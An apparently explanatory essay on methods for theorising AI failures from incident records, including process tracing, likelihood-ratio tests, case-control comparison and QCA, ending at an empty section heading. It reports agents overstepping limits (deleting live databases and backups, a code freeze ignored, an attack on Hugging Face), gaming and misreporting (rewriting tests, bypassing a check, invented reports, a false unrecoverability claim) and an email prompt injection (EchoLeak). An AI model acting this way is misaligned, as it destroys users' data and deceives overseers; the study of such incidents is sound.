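# Methods for building theories of AI failure from documented incidents

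## What incident records contain and what a theory of failure claims

An AI incident is a documented event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted against the intent of the people running it. Journalists, volunteers, companies and governments keep records of such events. Some readers use the records to look for warnings, and others to learn why AI systems fail. A theory of failure is a general claim about why they fail. It specifies a cause, the steps by which that cause produces failures, and the systems and conditions to which the claim applies.

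A record of one event falls far short of such a theory. In April 2026 a coding agent (a program in which a language model writes and runs code with little supervision) deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform that rental businesses use to manage reservations. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, recorded the event in its public monitor as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to that entry, the agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor, also deleted all the backups, and caused a 30-hour outage.

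Anyone claiming that agents trained in this way disregard instructions would need much more evidence than the entry contains. They would need to show that somebody had given the agent an instruction that the deletion broke, and that the instruction was in the text the agent was working from. The OECD entry attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, and an agent that misreads a task has not disregarded it. They would also need grounds for blaming the training rather than, say, an access key with too many permissions, which means knowing roughly what a differently trained agent would have done with the same key. Because the claim also covers agents that nobody at PocketOS was using, they would need to know how other agents with the same training behave, including all those that could have deleted a database and did not.

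### Incidents, near misses, hazards and demonstrated vulnerabilities

Which events get recorded depends on how the record's keepers define an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss, an event that could have ended in harm but did not, therefore counts as a hazard.

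The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, uses a different threshold. Its editors, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that an alleged "near harm" is enough to make an incident. Their example is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where only the surrounding circumstances prevented harm. They record dangers that have not yet occurred, or that nobody has yet detected, separately as "issues". A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), also accepts potential harm, but its definition covers only events that have become public, which excludes even very damaging events that a company keeps secret.

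In a demonstrated vulnerability, a researcher shows that an attack or failure can happen, but there is no victim. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of failures and attacks involving agents, sorts its records into attacks and misuse in the wild, safety failures that no adversary triggered, disclosed vulnerabilities, and research demonstrations. It separately marks whether a real party suffered real consequences. This distinction is useful for building theories because a demonstration shows what happens under conditions the researcher chose, which may be rare in ordinary use.

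Legal definitions are narrower, because they trigger duties. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. This excludes near misses. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, defines a "critical safety incident" through four clauses. Three require actual harm, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. New York's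 RAISE Act has adopted California's definition.

Two examples show how much the wording matters. One is the PocketOS deletion. The other is a hypothetical case in which a model evades its developer's monitoring, the developer catches it, and no harm follows.

| Definition | PocketOS deletion | Model evades monitoring, no harm |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident if harm was near, otherwise perhaps an issue |
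| AIAAIC | Incident, since it became public | Outside, unless it becomes public |
| EU AI Act | Only if the system is "high-risk" and the harm to property serious | Outside |
| California SB 53 | Outside | Inside, if the deception clause's conditions hold |

The EU and California definitions cover nearly opposite kinds of events. A researcher who read only Californian reports might think AI failure consists of deception and lost control, while one who read only European reports would see accidents with victims. Neither law would cover a model that cheats on a programming exercise inside a laboratory, although much of the theory about why AI systems misbehave starts from such events. A study of failure therefore needs a wider definition of "incident" that includes acts against the operators' intent even when nobody is harmed.

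The European rules also require a judgement about causes before an incident enters the record. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Harms whose connection to an AI system is hard to see will therefore tend to go unreported. But until providers have informed the authorities, the article forbids them to alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, a safeguard that few voluntary schemes offer investigators.

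### Misalignment and reward hacking

Theories built on these events often use the term misalignment, which means that a system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers or users did not intend, as distinct from failing because it lacks ability or information. Suppose an agent is told to clear out a test database and leave the live one alone. If it deletes the live database because an engineer mislabelled it as a test copy, the agent lacked information. If the label is correct and the agent can see the order, but it deletes the live database anyway to clear an error that was blocking its task, that is misalignment. Newspaper accounts of the two cases could be identical. The deletion of a live database by the company Replit's coding agent in 2025, during a freeze on changes, is a candidate for misalignment.

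Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, without doing the intended task. Developers often train coding models by running tests on the code they produce and rewarding the model when the tests pass. A model that rewrites the tests so that they always pass gets the full reward even though its program still does not work. The flaw explains why the model could cheat and why cheating was rewarded. The further claim that such a model will also misbehave when no score is at stake is much more contested.

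### What each kind of record contains and leaves out

Most public incident records begin with news reports. Contributors submit these and other public documents to the AI Incident Database, whose editors merge reports of the same event into one numbered incident. In March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). By the end of July the numbering had reached 1618, after 148 additions in three months (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The database's *About* page credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and anonymous contributors, who come next, with 156 between them.

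Nearly every entry in the database has a title, a description, an approximate date, the alleged deployer, the parties harmed and the system involved. The entries contain much less information about causes. Outside groups have designed schemes for coding it. One of these, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, links a system's purpose to its techniques and technical failures, and marks each entry as "known" or "potential". When the database held a little over 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 188 coded under that scheme, about a quarter. In 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues still found such fields inconsistently filled. Researchers at MIT now use language models to classify the reports instead, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compares eight models with expert reviewers. Faster coding still has limits, because neither a model nor an expert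 can code a fact that is missing from the report.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost fully automated process. A news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, first from a summary of the event and then article by article, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title, summary and details from three of the articles, and the software then merges events whose summaries are similar. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports. So a language model working from press coverage wrote the statement that the PocketOS agent had misinterpreted a routine task, which reads like a finding about the cause.

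This method produces a collection more than ten times the size of the AI Incident Database. An undated copy of the monitor's front page from 2026 puts the OECD's total at about 19,533 incidents and hazards. The two totals measure different things because the OECD's includes hazards, some of them remote. One entry, the OECD's *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026), covers academic studies which found that most widely used agents lack formal risk assessments, though no direct harm had followed. Another covers a warning that advanced AI might cause a global collapse in asset values. Neither entry describes a system failing, so anyone counting failures would have to remove such entries first.

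Press-based records also lack evidence that could show whether an agent misread an instruction or ignored it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that publicly available data leave out an agent's chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an action) and its browser history. Public reports often omit the system's configuration and the number of people affected, and they cover only events that somebody noticed and chose to publicise.

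Developers can fill some of these gaps because they hold the logs and see failures inside their own laboratories that no journalist would hear of. They publish some of this information in incident disclosures and in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how they tested it and what they found. But the developer decides what to include, and outsiders can seldom check the account. Press coverage does little to correct for this. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists 34 reports for a single November 2025 incident, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets. The entry attributes the discovery to Anthropic, so the 34 reports are not 34 separate observations of what the agent did.

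Even a candid developer has a limited view of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Logs may also omit important information or may have been destroyed.

In an independent investigation, an outside party examines the developer's evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published one in August 2026 on an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators can quote the agents' messages and reconstruct the order of events. But such investigations are scarce and tend to follow spectacular events, which may have unusual causes. They also depend on what the developer agrees to hand over.

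### Four claims that an incident might support

Arguments about AI failures often go wrong because the record supports one claim and the author draws another.

The easiest claim to support is that a failure is possible, because one accurately described incident is enough. The PocketOS incident shows that a coding agent with access to a live system can delete a database and its backups in seconds. It would show that an agent can override an explicit order only if the record established that the order existed and was available to the agent when it acted.

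To explain how the failure came about, an investigator must also know what information and permissions the agent had and what it did in which order, and then judge whether the harm would have occurred if some part of this had been different. Mandatory reporting would not remove the difficulty of judging this. Paeth and colleagues warn that the judgment may be impossible to make, because nobody can observe what would have happened had the AI system behaved differently.

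A detailed record of one incident does not show how often that kind of failure happens. Estimating a rate requires knowing the number of occasions on which the failure could have occurred. Ten deleted databases would be alarming if agents had worked on a thousand live systems, but much less so if they had worked on ten million. Incident databases built from press reports record failures but not uneventful sessions, so researchers cannot calculate rates from them without figures from another source, usually the developer.

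The remaining claim is a prediction about other systems, such as next year's models or a rival company's agents. It requires a reason to think that those systems share the cause. At least two explanations fit the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its data, and they imply risks for different systems. If the cause was an access key that opened everything, the prediction applies to any agent with a similar key, whoever trained it. If the cause was the model's training, the prediction applies to models with similar training, perhaps even where permissions are tight.

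These claims are more independent of one another than they look. An insurer could estimate the rate of deletions quite well without knowing what causes them. Understanding one deletion completely, as an engineer might, also wouldn't reveal the rate. The sentence "agents trained in this way disregard instructions" combines several of these claims: it states that the training causes the behaviour, implies that the behaviour is fairly common, and extends to agents that nobody has examined.

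Researchers have three main ways of collecting the missing evidence. In single-case analysis, they reconstruct one incident step by step to find what caused it. In cross-case comparison, they code many incidents on the same variables and look for patterns. In reproduction, they recreate the conditions of an incident in a test and change one suspected cause at a time to see whether the failure goes away.

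## The case for studying one incident in depth

More one-paragraph records of deleted databases would not show whether the access key or the model's training was to blame at PocketOS, because either cause ends in a deleted database. The two explanations involve different events before the deletion, so supporters of single-case analysis examine the sequence of events within the incident. An incident is one entry in an incident database, but it may contain hundreds of observations, such as every instruction the agent received, every file it opened, and every command and error message, in order.

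Political scientists call this process tracing. Alexander George and Andrew Bennett (2005), in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences*, describe it as identifying the steps that connect a supposed cause to an outcome. They illustrate it with a row of fifty dominoes, all but the first and last hidden by a screen. An observer leaves the room and returns to find both visible dominoes lying flat. The first may have set off a chain, but somebody may also have bumped the table or pushed the two over separately. The observer can't settle the question by measuring the visible dominoes more carefully, but might by removing the screen, because a chain reaction and a bumped table would probably leave the middle dominoes lying differently.

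Press records of AI incidents mostly describe only the first and last events, such as a user giving an agent a task and a database disappearing. Enough of these records might show that agents with broad permissions delete more databases, but they would not show how the permissions contributed to any particular deletion, or whether they contributed at all.

James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz (1991) made a related argument about organisations in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*. An airline cannot wait for enough crashes to do statistics, so it has to learn more from each one. It can record more aspects of the event and collect the interpretations of people who saw it from different positions. It can also study events that nearly happened, which March and his co-authors call near-histories, and work out how a small change would have altered the result. They acknowledged that these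 methods can mislead. A near collision shows both that two aircraft could have collided and that the crews avoided it, so an airline can take it as a warning or as reassurance. The members of an organisation can also agree on a stable but false account of an event.

### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, developed an influential theory of failure from a single accident, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on the backup pipes shut, so no water came through. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. Operators believed the valve had closed, because the indicator light in the control room showed only whether it had received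 the signal to close. As coolant drained away, a reading on another instrument led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that "operator error" was a poor explanation for the Three Mile Island accident, since the operators' decisions made sense given what their instruments showed. He blamed two properties of the plant. One was interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand in time. The other was tight coupling, meaning that each step follows the last too quickly and directly for anyone to intervene. In a system with both, some combination of small failures will eventually defeat the safeguards. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, however rare they are. Adding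 safety devices, such as the plant's relief valve, can even make matters worse, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

This is a good advertisement for single-case analysis. Had an editor been filling in a database field marked "cause", the shut valves, the stuck valve, the misleading light and the operators' decision would all have been defensible entries, and the way they combined would have been lost. (Perrow did not stop at one case. His book goes on to chemical plants, ships, aircraft and dams.)

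Researchers at Berkeley replied with case studies of their own. They spent long periods with the crews of US aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and the operators of an electricity grid, who all ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. Perrow had argued that complexity requires people on the spot to make decisions, that tight coupling requires central control, and that no organisation can manage both. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described carriers that seemed to manage both. The crews followed a strict hierarchy in routine work but deferred to whoever had the relevant skill when the pace rose, and even the most junior person on deck could halt flight operations.

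Close study led careful researchers to opposite lessons, partly because Perrow started from an accident and the Berkeley group from organisations with good records. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist of industrial disasters, later objected that Perrow gave no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling, which makes it easy to find both after any accident. Scott Sagan made better use of the detail in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He first worked out where the two theories made different predictions about the handling of American nuclear weapons, then searched the archives for relevant episodes. He found a series of close calls, some during the Cuban missile crisis, and judged that they fitted Perrow's theory better, although no accidental nuclear detonation had ever occurred.

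### Van Evera's tests

Sagan's approach depends on knowing which details the rival explanations disagree about, and how strongly. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) names four kinds of test. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain viable, but passing proves little. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms a hypothesis, but failing does little to weaken it. A doubly decisive test gives strong evidence whether the hypothesis passes or fails, while a straw-in-the-wind test gives only weak evidence either way.

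Bennett and other methodologists later restated these tests in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under the hypothesis ÷ its probability under the rival)

If an investigator looks for the evidence and does not find it, the same rule applies, using the probabilities of *not* finding it. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

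| Test | Probability under the hypothesis | Probability under the rival | Finding it multiplies the odds by | Its absence multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | about 0.7 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | about 0.05 |
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | about 0.67 |

Suppose the hypothesis is that an agent defied an order to leave a live database alone and deleted it, and the rival is that it mistook the database for a test copy. The order's presence in the text the agent was working from is hoop evidence, because an agent can hardly defy an order it never received, but many agents that make honest mistakes have received such orders too. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, finding the order raises the probability of defiance to about 66%, and its absence lowers it to about 9%.

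Now suppose the logs show that, just before the deletion, the model wrote that the database was live and off limits. This sentence is a smoking gun, and by itself it raises the probability from 50% to about 94%, or odds of 15 to 1. Finding the order in the model's text as well adds nothing, because the model could not have cited the order unless it was there. Multiplying the two ratios, 1.9 and 15, to get odds of 28.5 to 1 would count the same evidence twice. Because entries can overlap in this way, a log with hundreds of entries contains far fewer than hundreds of separate tests.

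A bigger difficulty is estimating the probabilities. A single incident can't show how often confused agents write sentences like that one, so an investigator has to learn this from other incidents or experiments, or else guess. This seems to me the main limit on the claim that one case can be enough on its own, although when the evidence strongly favors one explanation, the conclusion can hold even if the guesses are rough.

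Failing to find clear evidence that a model was misaligned does little to show that it wasn't. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model, was given a small coding job that included installing an automatic check on a software library. The library already contained so many errors that the check blocked the model's own work. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. To find out whether it was knowingly acting against the developer's wishes, the researchers let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. A model hiding something should choose a narrow review more often after cheating, and this one never did. The researchers concluded that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that they could easily be wrong, since the model might have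 recognised the test or misunderstood it.

### The records that an AI investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues have worked out which causes an investigator should consider when an AI agent fails, and which records are relevant to each. They adapted methods that aviation investigators use to study human error, and they sort causes into three groups.

System factors are features the developer builds in that stay the same from one use to the next: the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (ordinary software that passes text and commands between the model and its tools). Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an ambiguous task, more access than the agent needs, or a web page containing hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did, such as overlooking an input,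 misunderstanding it, choosing a poor action or carrying out a sound choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe behaviour and assume nothing about human-like thought. In their scheme, system and contextual factors produce these errors.

Different records help to identify different groups of factors. User prompts, the outside material an agent read, and the permissions, state and error messages of its tools help to identify contextual factors. Change logs, system documentation and scaffolding logs help to identify system factors. The model's reasoning traces and timestamped actions help with all three groups, though how far anyone can trust a reasoning trace is a separate problem. Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records that Perrow would also have wanted, such as records of who approved a design change and which risks the company had accepted.

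Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public record establishes that the email was malicious and that Copilot's filters failed, but not whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or distinguished them and complied anyway. Determining which happened would require the logs and reasoning traces, which Microsoft had not published.

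Such records can also be deleted or never stored. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. An investigator who starts more than a month after an incident may find evidence of only the last events in the causal chain.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the code. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin posted about the work every day, and SaaStr later published its own account.

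Problems began before the deletion. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* recounts that on 17 July, the eighth day, Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, had given eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the order existed only as text. The development and live versions of the application also shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised.

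The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1152, with five reports, under a title about unauthorised destructive commands during a code freeze. At least three explanations fit that title:

- **Override.** The agent had the freeze order in front of it, had enough information to tell that the data were live, and ran the command anyway. This would be misalignment.
- **Mistaken copy.** The agent treated the shared database as a development copy that it could safely reset. It would still have broken the freeze, but without the information that real records were at stake.
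- **Lost order.** After more than 100 hours of work, the scaffolding had cut or summarised the earlier conversation, and the freeze order was no longer in the text that the model received.

| Evidence | Override | Mistaken copy | Lost order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text supplied to the model just before the deletion | Contains the freeze order | May contain it | Lacks it |
| Database names and settings visible to the agent | Identify the data as live | Do not, or mislead | Could do either |
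| What the model wrote before the command | May mention the freeze or the live data | May describe resetting a test database | Does not mention the freeze |

Replit's logs could supply most of this, but the public evidence is much weaker. The best-known item is the agent's confession that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and violated explicit instructions. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that the agent confessed when Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze. His question contained the accusation. A model inclined to agree with its user could have given much the same answer under any of the three explanations, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

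The agent also cited an order not to make further changes without explicit permission, using words that were not in Lemkin's question. It evidently had access to the order when it answered, which counts slightly against the explanation that it had lost the order. But it may have looked the order up only after he asked.

An important step in the story also depends on the agent's claim that it acted after database queries came back empty. SaaStr's account repeats this claim without explaining why queries to a database with more than a thousand records would return nothing. The queries may have been faulty, or an earlier command may have already removed the data, in which case the famous deletion was not the decisive event. Researchers would need the query log to tell which happened.

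The agent's later claim that nobody could restore the data needs its own explanation. Lemkin did recover the data, as Fortune (2025) reported, and SaaStr called the false claim deception. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. The deception hypothesis requires the agent to have known that recovery was possible (a hoop test), so Masad's statement, if true, seriously weakens it. Masad had an interest in saying this, and Replit's public quick-start guide described the rollback feature, so the model might have learned of it without those documents. Still, an agent trying to hide the damage would have little reason to tell the user that it was permanent. Ignorance looks like the better explanation here, though it does not explain the reports the agent invented the day before.

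The public evidence does not establish whether override or mistaken copy explains the deletion. The success of Replit's remedy would not establish this either, because the company began separating development databases from live ones, which would protect the live data under both explanations. According to NDTV, Masad also promised a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened. It could settle the question only if it included the text the model received in the minutes before the deletion, which Lemkin's posts did not contain in full.

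### METR's proposal for independent investigations

Replit's customers could tolerate the uncertainty because separating the databases removed the immediate danger. Uncertainty is harder to tolerate when an agent gets past such barriers. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to investigations that independent researchers would lead or at least review. The aim is to learn about the models' propensities. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses that term for what models will try to do.

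According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's first questions are about the incident itself. METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards running, and how the agents' reasoning changed during it. It also wants them to find out whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether separate copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

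METR then asks whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful behaviour, strengthened the misconduct, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. Ezell and colleagues treat training as one possible factor among many, whereas METR focuses on the motives behind the behaviour and how training produced them.

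METR wants investigators to have enough access to read logs, interview staff, run the models in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier episodes of the same kind. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Much of this work uses comparison and reproduction to explain a single incident, and it would supply the probabilities that Van Evera's tests require and that the incident alone cannot provide.

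METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to get basic facts out sooner. Its May 2026 report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so most incidents would get a short inquiry at best.

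## The case for comparing many incidents

Suppose Replit released every log from July 2025, when its agent deleted a live database, and an investigator showed that the agent could not have done so if it had been able to write only to a test copy. That would show how broad access contributed to one incident, but not why some coding agents destroy data and others don't, because many other agents may have had the same access and done no damage. Comparing cases can help explain this difference if researchers include cases in which nothing went wrong.

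Famous incidents may also be unusual. Few users work with an agent for as long as Jason Lemkin did or post about it every day, and the Replit deletion became famous partly because of his posts. Comparison might also have helped settle the dispute between Perrow and the Berkeley group. A researcher could have put the organisations that both sides studied into one sample and checked whether complexity and tight coupling were more common among those that had accidents.

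Uneventful deployments matter because they can show that an apparent cause of failure is just as common when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a researcher collects 20 deployments in which a coding agent destroyed data that its users wanted to keep, and finds that 18 of the agents had broad write access, meaning permission to change almost any file or database. The researcher then examines 200 deployments from the same period in which nothing went wrong and finds that 180 of those agents had broad write access too, so the rate is 90% in both groups.

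| | Failed | Did not fail | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad write access | 18 | 180 | 9.1% |
| Narrow write access | 2 | 20 | 9.1% |

Agents with broad access failed no more often than the others. If only 60 of the 200 trouble-free deployments had allowed broad access, 18 of 78 deployments with broad access would have failed (23%), against 2 of 142 with narrow access (1.4%). The 20 failures are the same in both scenarios, so a researcher who counted only failures could not tell which scenario was true.

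Comparison has limits too, since it cannot detect a cause that every case shares. Every house fire needs oxygen, but a survey of burned and unburned houses would not reveal this, since both contain oxygen. If every company gave its agents broad access, restricting that access might prevent most deletions, but comparing deployments could not show this. A close study of one incident or an experiment might.

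### From choosing cases to testing an association

The researcher has to decide what counts as one case and which population to draw cases from. Failed and trouble-free deployments should come from the same population, since comparing failures at start-ups with successes at banks would mostly show how start-ups differ from banks. The choice of cases can reverse a result. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents and found that most of them harmed people who were not using the system. They note that an earlier study of 639 reports on AI in general found that the victim was usually the user.

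Serious failures are rare, so examining every trouble-free deployment would waste effort. Epidemiologists study rare diseases by comparing all the patients they can find with only a sample of healthy people, and the same design would work here. Sampling distorts the failure rates but not the odds ratio, which compares the odds of broad access among the failures with the odds among the trouble-free deployments. The odds ratio is (18 ÷ 2) ÷ (180 ÷ 20), or 1, in the table above, meaning no association, and 21 in the alternative scenario. If the researcher had examined only a tenth of the trouble-free deployments in the table and found 18 with broad access and 2 without, the odds ratio would still be 1.

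The next step is a codebook, which defines each variable and the evidence sufficient to mark it as present. Li and colleagues started from published lists of harms and failures and revised them as they read. Two of them practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and then discussed every disagreement. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures of the companies involved, fixed its codebook before coding began and had two language models apply it. Fixing the codebook in advance prevents researchers from adjusting the categories to suit the result, but makes them less likely to notice something new. Coders can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake or an assumption.

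Some codes also go beyond the evidence in the reports. When a report did not establish whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues coded the worst case they could imagine. In one report, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong. This is defensible in a catalogue of risks, but a researcher who used these codes to test what causes harm would be treating a guess as an outcome.

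Ideally, whoever codes the suspected causes should not know which deployments failed. A coder who knows that an agent wiped a database may call its permissions "broad" when the same permissions would have seemed normal in an uneventful deployment. Blinding is hardly possible with news reports, because the failure is usually in the headline.

Once the cases are coded, the researcher can calculate the association and ask how far chance might have affected it. Although the odds ratio in the first table is exactly 1, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 4.6, because only two failures involved narrow access. Broad access could multiply the odds of failure by four and still produce a table like this one. The example removes the reason for suspecting broad access without proving it harmless. (The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which twenty deployments of the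 same model may not be.)

Another factor might also be hiding an effect. Suppose that experienced teams give their agents broad access more often but also supervise them better. The deployments in the first table could then divide as follows:

- **Experienced teams:** 6 of 150 deployments with broad access failed (4%), and none of the 4 with narrow access did.
- **Inexperienced teams:** 12 of 48 deployments with broad access failed (25%), against 2 of 18 with narrow access (11%).

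These figures add up to the same totals, yet broad access now looks dangerous, at least for inexperienced teams. The researcher can discover this only by recording experience, and there may be other factors that nobody thought to record, so even a strong association is not yet a causal explanation. A researcher who finds a pattern by trying many such divisions should also check it on new cases, since some division will nearly always look interesting by chance.

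### Qualitative comparative analysis

Giving an agent broad access might be harmless when it works on a copy of the data and disastrous when the copy and the live version share a database, as they did at Replit. Statistical methods can test for combinations like this, but they need many cases, and a researcher may have detailed records of only a few dozen. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis, or QCA, in 1987 for samples of about this size. Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, describe it as a way to formalise the comparisons researchers make when they know each case well. *AegisShield* (2025), a study of an AI tool for anticipating cyberattacks that applied QCA to 15 cases, gives the method's usual range as 5 to 50 cases.

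The simplest version treats every condition as either present or absent. Grofman and Schneider (2009), in *An Introduction to Crisp Set QCA*, explain this version and compare it with logistic regression, which would usually estimate how much each condition adds to the odds of the outcome. QCA looks instead for combinations of conditions that are regularly followed by the outcome. (A more elaborate version uses fuzzy sets, in which an agent's access could be, say, 0.7 broad.)

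The researcher lists every possible combination in a truth table and sorts the cases into its rows. This table contains 30 invented deployments, 12 of which lost live data.

| Broad write access | Live and test data share a database | Agent can delete without approval | Deployments | Lost live data | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
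| Yes | No | Yes | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Yes | No | No | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 | – | – |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | – | – |
| No | No | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A row's consistency is the share of its cases that had the outcome. Researchers usually aim for at least 0.8, according to *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* (2021), which used QCA on 19 cases to find out what leads people to adopt an encryption program. Only the top two rows reach that level. They differ only in whether the agent needed approval, so approval seems to make no difference and the researcher can drop it. That leaves the combination of broad access and a shared database. Ten of the 11 deployments with this combination lost data (a consistency of 0.91), and they account for 10 of the 12 losses (a coverage of 0.83). Broad access alone explains the losses much less well, because all 12 deployments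 that lost data had it, but so did 12 of the 18 that did not.

Two rows have no cases, because nobody combined narrow access with a shared database. QCA researchers call such rows remainders and can handle them in three ways. They can assume nothing about them, which leaves the result unchanged. They can make whatever assumptions give the shortest answer. Here that means supposing that these deployments would also have lost data, so that a shared database alone appears to be enough. Or they can accept only assumptions that existing knowledge makes plausible. An agent with narrow access could seldom delete a live database, so a researcher who took this approach would keep both conditions. The published result can therefore depend on what the researcher believes would have happened in the rows without cases.

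Unlike a regression, the table also shows which cases need another look. Two deployments lost data even though their databases were separate, and one kept its data even though all three conditions were present. The researcher would reread the logs of these three deployments and might find a condition missing from the table.

The method's main weakness is that a few cases can strongly affect the result. If the researcher had miscoded one of the six losses in the top row, the row's consistency would fall to 0.71 and it would no longer qualify. With no assumptions about the empty rows, the analysis would then imply, absurdly, that agents lose data when they have broad access, share a database and *need* human approval to delete anything. Extra conditions make this worse because each one doubles the number of rows. *The truth table*, a tutorial, uses a table of European countries with five conditions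 and so 32 rows. Several rows contain no country, and one contains only Germany. Ten conditions would require 1,024 rows.

QCA also needs cases without the outcome. *Qualitative comparative analysis of factors influencing patient safety events in healthcare* applies it to 20 cases from reported safety incidents. Researchers who have only incidents can still compare severe ones with mild ones, but they will learn what makes incidents worse rather than what makes them happen.

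### What researchers have learned from comparing AI incidents

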